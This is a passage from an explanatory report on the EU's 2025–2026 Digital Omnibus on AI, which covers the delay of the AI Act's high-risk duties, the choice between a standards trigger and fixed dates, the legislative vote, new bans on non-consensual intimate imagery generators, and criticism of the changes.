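Germany's digital ministry asked for more in a draft paper from late October. It proposed a one-year delay, lighter duties for small companies, and the removal of the fundamental rights impact assessment that some users of high-risk systems must carry out (Bertuzzi, 2025, *German digital ministry asks for significant softening, delays of EU AI Act*). EDRi had warned about this combination of delay and deregulation in July. Heise's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* reported that the German government's list of requests applied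 the extra year to both Annex III systems and AI in Annex I products. The rules for them would have started in August 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November, France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, joined Germany in backing a 12-month freeze on the Act's obligations for high-risk AI systems to give companies time to adapt, according to CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*.

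It is less clear when the Commission changed its mind. In late September it had not ruled out delaying the high-risk duties by up to a year, according to CEWSE's *Debate on the future of EU AI regulation* (2025), a notice on the website of the SGH Warsaw School of Economics. Yet on 10 October Stieffatre still found Virkkunen reluctant to reopen the issue. By the Berlin summit, the Commission was planning to ease the AI rules with French and German backing, according to Armangau and Genovese's *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (2025). The day after the summit, it proposed delaying the high-risk duties.

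## What did the EU delay in the end, and what did it leave in place?

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the AI Act that would delay the duties for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have applied. It postponed them by 16 months for Annex III systems and by a year for AI in Annex I products. It left in place the duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025.

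### A delay tied to the standards

The Commission proposed tying the start of the duties to its own decision that companies had enough support to comply, rather than to a new fixed date. According to the Swedish government's memorandum to parliament on the proposal, *Omnibus VII; regelförenklingar på det digitala området* (Regeringen, 2025), this support could consist of standards, specifications or guidelines. The duties would start six months after the decision for Annex III systems and 12 months after it for Annex I products. Even without a decision, they would start no later than 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

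The Commission's proposal to wait for standards closely matched Kristersson's objection to a law taking effect before its standards existed. But the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) overstated the offer by saying companies would "only have to apply the rules" once the necessary tools and standards were in place. The proposal's final dates meant that the duties could still have started without any standards. The Commission could also have started the countdown with its own guidelines, which carry less legal weight than a harmonised standard.

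The table shows the start dates that would have applied if the Commission had confirmed on 1 September 2026 that the standards were ready. It compares the firm that sells CV-sorting software with a company that makes a medical device containing high-risk AI.

| Product | Original Act | Proposal, with confirmation on 1 September 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-sorting software (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 1 March 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
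| Medical device (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The final law gave the CV firm 16 extra months, while the proposal would have given it seven. The difference is larger for the device maker, which got a year instead of a month.

The fixed dates in the final law match the latest possible dates in the Commission's proposal. Companies therefore got the longest delay the Commission had offered, even if the standards are ready early.

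### Why the legislators preferred fixed dates

Sweden was among those with doubts about the trigger. A week before the Commission's proposal, Kristersson presented his government's EU policy statement to the Swedish parliament. He said that "the European economy needs simpler rules now" and complained that the European Parliament had met simplification proposals with 1,000 amendments. He said his government had made its own proposals on AI, but did not mention the AI Act or a pause.

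The government was more specific in its memorandum of 19 December, writing that several high-risk provisions were hard to apply without harmonised standards. It welcomed the later start but thought the EU should consider setting a definite date. Kristersson had made the same argument about standards in June, and the government now clearly applied it to high-risk systems.

The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv), an employers' organisation, argued for a definite date at more length. It had at first welcomed the proposal. In its *EU pauses rules on high-risk AI* (2025), it warned companies that the duties could start early, with only six to 12 months' notice. By January it wanted to drop the trigger. Its *Digital Omnibus* (2026) argues that companies cannot change their operations in six months or less, usually need at least 24 months to adjust to new standards, and cannot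 plan investments or adapt their quality systems without a known date. The Confederation asked for a single date for Annexes I and III, no earlier than 2 August 2028.

In August 2026 the CV firm would not have known whether it had seven months left or 16. If it prepared for the earlier date, it might spend money on tests that a later standard would change. If it waited, it might have to do all the work in half a year.

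A fixed date also gives companies less reason to delay the standards. But if the standards are ready before that date, people may have to wait longer than necessary for the Act's protections.

The Council and the European Parliament both rejected the trigger, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Parliament's committees wanted fixed dates for "predictability and legal certainty", as *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*, by the technology law society SCL, reports. The Swedish employers reasoned similarly but proposed a single date. The legislators kept a gap between the dates for the two annexes because the original Act had one.

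### From the proposal to the law

The legislators had to finish by 2 August 2026. Otherwise the original dates would have applied, probably before the standards were ready, as Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* pointed out. The Council settled its position in March 2026, and the Parliament followed on 26 March. Their first attempt at a compromise failed in April, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They reached a deal early on 7 May after nine hours of talks.

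Arba Kokalari of Sweden and Michael McNamara of Ireland, who had both taken part in the 2025 debate, led the Parliament's side as co-rapporteurs, the MEPs who steer a law through. Kokalari represented the internal market committee and McNamara the civil liberties committee, according to the Parliament's press release on the deal. The final law delayed only part of the Act and gave fixed dates, which met the conditions both had set in 2025.

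The Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Swedish MEPs voted 19 to 2 in favour. Support was down from March, when 569 MEPs backed the Parliament's negotiating position. iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*, a post by a compliance software company, takes the drop as a sign that simplification had become more divisive. The drop is weak evidence of growing support for the original deadlines, because 135 of the 174 abstentions came from three right-wing groups, while most Greens and Social Democrats voted in favour.

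The Council gave its approval on 29 June, and the EU published the law in its Official Journal on 24 July.

Kokalari told entrepreneurs and engineers that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". She meant a pause in the rules, not the pause in AI development that some safety campaigners want. The pause was also narrower than her phrase suggests. The EPP Group's *Agreement reached* (2026) quotes her earlier, more exact statement from May, when she spoke of pausing "the high-risk requirements".

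### New bans and other changes

The largest addition in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a ban on AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of identifiable people without their consent, and on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The Commission had not proposed this ban, which is unrelated to standards. The Council and the Parliament each added a version in March, largely in response to "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photos of people into nude images.

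A provider breaks the ban if it offers a system for this purpose, or if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lacks adequate safeguards. The maker of a general image generator therefore has to take reasonable steps to prevent this use, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its output. Users break the ban only if they use a system in order to make such material. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, with no exemption for systems already on the market, according to the law firm Cooley.

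Since 2 August 2026, providers of new systems that generate text, images, audio or video have also had to mark the output so that machines can detect that it is AI-generated. Providers of systems already on the market got four more months. The Commission and the Council had wanted six months, and the Parliament three.

The law also changes how the Act treats AI in products. It largely removes machinery from the Act's high-risk regime and requires the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery rules, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The Parliament had wanted the same approach for all the product laws in the main part of Annex I. For products such as medical devices and toys, the Commission can lift individual AI Act duties if the product's own safety law gives equal protection. The legislators also clarified that AI used only to add convenience or improve performance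 does not count as a safety component, as long as its failure would not endanger anyone.

Other changes include:

- **Training staff.** Companies must support their employees' understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. The Commission had wanted to remove the duty from companies altogether.
- **Registration.** A provider that works in a high-risk area but concludes that its own system is not high-risk must still register it, in a simpler form. The Commission had wanted to drop this requirement too.
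- **Bias checks.** Companies may use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity, if this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The CV firm could do so, subject to safeguards.
- **Mid-sized companies.** Firms that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business but have fewer than 750 employees get simpler documentation and lower maximum fines.
- **Regulatory sandboxes.** Each country has until 2 August 2027, a year longer than before, to set up a sandbox, where companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision. The AI Office can open one for the whole EU.
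- **Supervision.** The AI Office alone will supervise most AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model.

### The dates that did not move

The legislators kept the original bans, the duties for general-purpose models, and the 2 August 2026 start date for enforcing those duties. From that day, chatbot providers also had to tell people they were talking to a machine, and users of AI had to label deepfakes. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies against seeing the law as "a broad pause on AI regulation in Europe".

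That is right about the law's scope, but for some high-risk systems the delay's effect may last well beyond 2027. The original Act exempted systems already on the market when the rules began, unless the provider later made significant changes to their design. The omnibus keeps this exemption and clarifies that it covers all units of the same type and model. If the CV firm lawfully sells a single copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that version afterwards without meeting the new requirements. The delay extends the exemption to systems first sold during the extra 16 months. Many AI products change often enough to lose the exemption, though a provider could have a reason to leave an old design alone. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

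### Did the EU weaken the law?

Consumer groups objected as soon as the Commission made its proposal. Agustín Reyna, head of BEUC, called it "deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech" (Armangau, *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*). Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan without the person knowing. After the deal in May, Reuters (2026) called the rules "watered-down" and reported that critics saw Europe caving in to large technology companies.

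Norwood's concern applies to the delay because credit scoring is an Annex III use. For 16 more months, a lender can use a scoring system that has not met the Act's requirements on bias and human oversight. Other laws, including data protection law, still give borrowers some protection.

Reyna's point about Big Tech applies less well to the delay. The extra time helps any company with a high-risk system, including banks, recruitment firms and makers of medical devices. The large American companies had been most concerned about the rules for general-purpose models, which stayed on schedule. Their lobby group CCIA welcomed the delay but complained that the Commission had missed "critical opportunities". CCIA wanted, for instance, a higher computing threshold for deciding which models count as posing a systemic risk.

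The European Commission defended the result in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), saying it would make the Act easier to implement while keeping its benefits for safety and fundamental rights. This claim fits the final text better than it would have fit the original proposal, because legislators restored the registration requirement and part of the duty to train staff, and added the new bans. But EDRi and its co-signatories had correctly warned in July 2025 that a delay would bring other changes with it. Even the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise had wanted legislators to deal with the dates separately, because the dates were urgent.

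Francine Cunningham of the law firm Bird & Bird also objected to the procedure, telling Euronews that omnibus proposals bypass the usual impact assessments and consultations. The Commission had consulted companies and member states about problems with the Act, but those consultations do not replace an assessment of how a particular delay would harm the people the Act protects.

Governments were also partly responsible for the delay. Many missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that enforce the Act, said Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies. Without those authorities, outside assessors could not get the official status they need to check high-risk systems. The legislators cited both the missing authorities and the late standards as reasons for the new dates.

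### Where things stood in late 2026

The AI omnibus was one part of the Commission's review of digital law. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed a separate omnibus on data and privacy rules and opened a "digital fitness check", a broader review with a public consultation. The Parliament was still working on the data proposal when it reached the AI deal in May 2026. Swedish employers grew unhappy with the negotiations on the wider package. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Näringslivets uppmaning till medlemsstaterna* called on member states to stop the Digital Omnibus proposal, apparently the one on data, and return to the Commission's original ambition.

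Sweden also kept working with other governments and technology companies on competitiveness. Its EU affairs minister, Jessica Rosencrantz, travelled to Paris on 2 December 2026 for a round table with European leaders and companies, according to Regeringskansliet's *EU-minister Jessica Rosencrantz till Paris för möte om AI och europeisk konkurrenskraft* (2026). The participants signed a declaration on strengthening Europe's position in technology and innovation, published as Regeringskansliet's *Deklaration om att stärka Europas ställning som en ledande kraft* (2026).

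The standards remained the main uncertainty for companies with high-risk systems. In July 2026 the legislators still described the standards as delayed and asked the Commission to have them and other support ready "in due time", but set few deadlines. Guidelines for AI in regulated products are due by 1 August 2027. Guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the Annex III duties begin.

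In early December 2026 those duties were a little less than a year away. If companies need 24 months to adjust to new standards, as the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise estimates, they would already be short of time even if every standard were finished. With the trigger gone, the Commission cannot delay the duties if the standards are late again. Companies would then have to comply without the standards, unless the EU amended the Act a second time.
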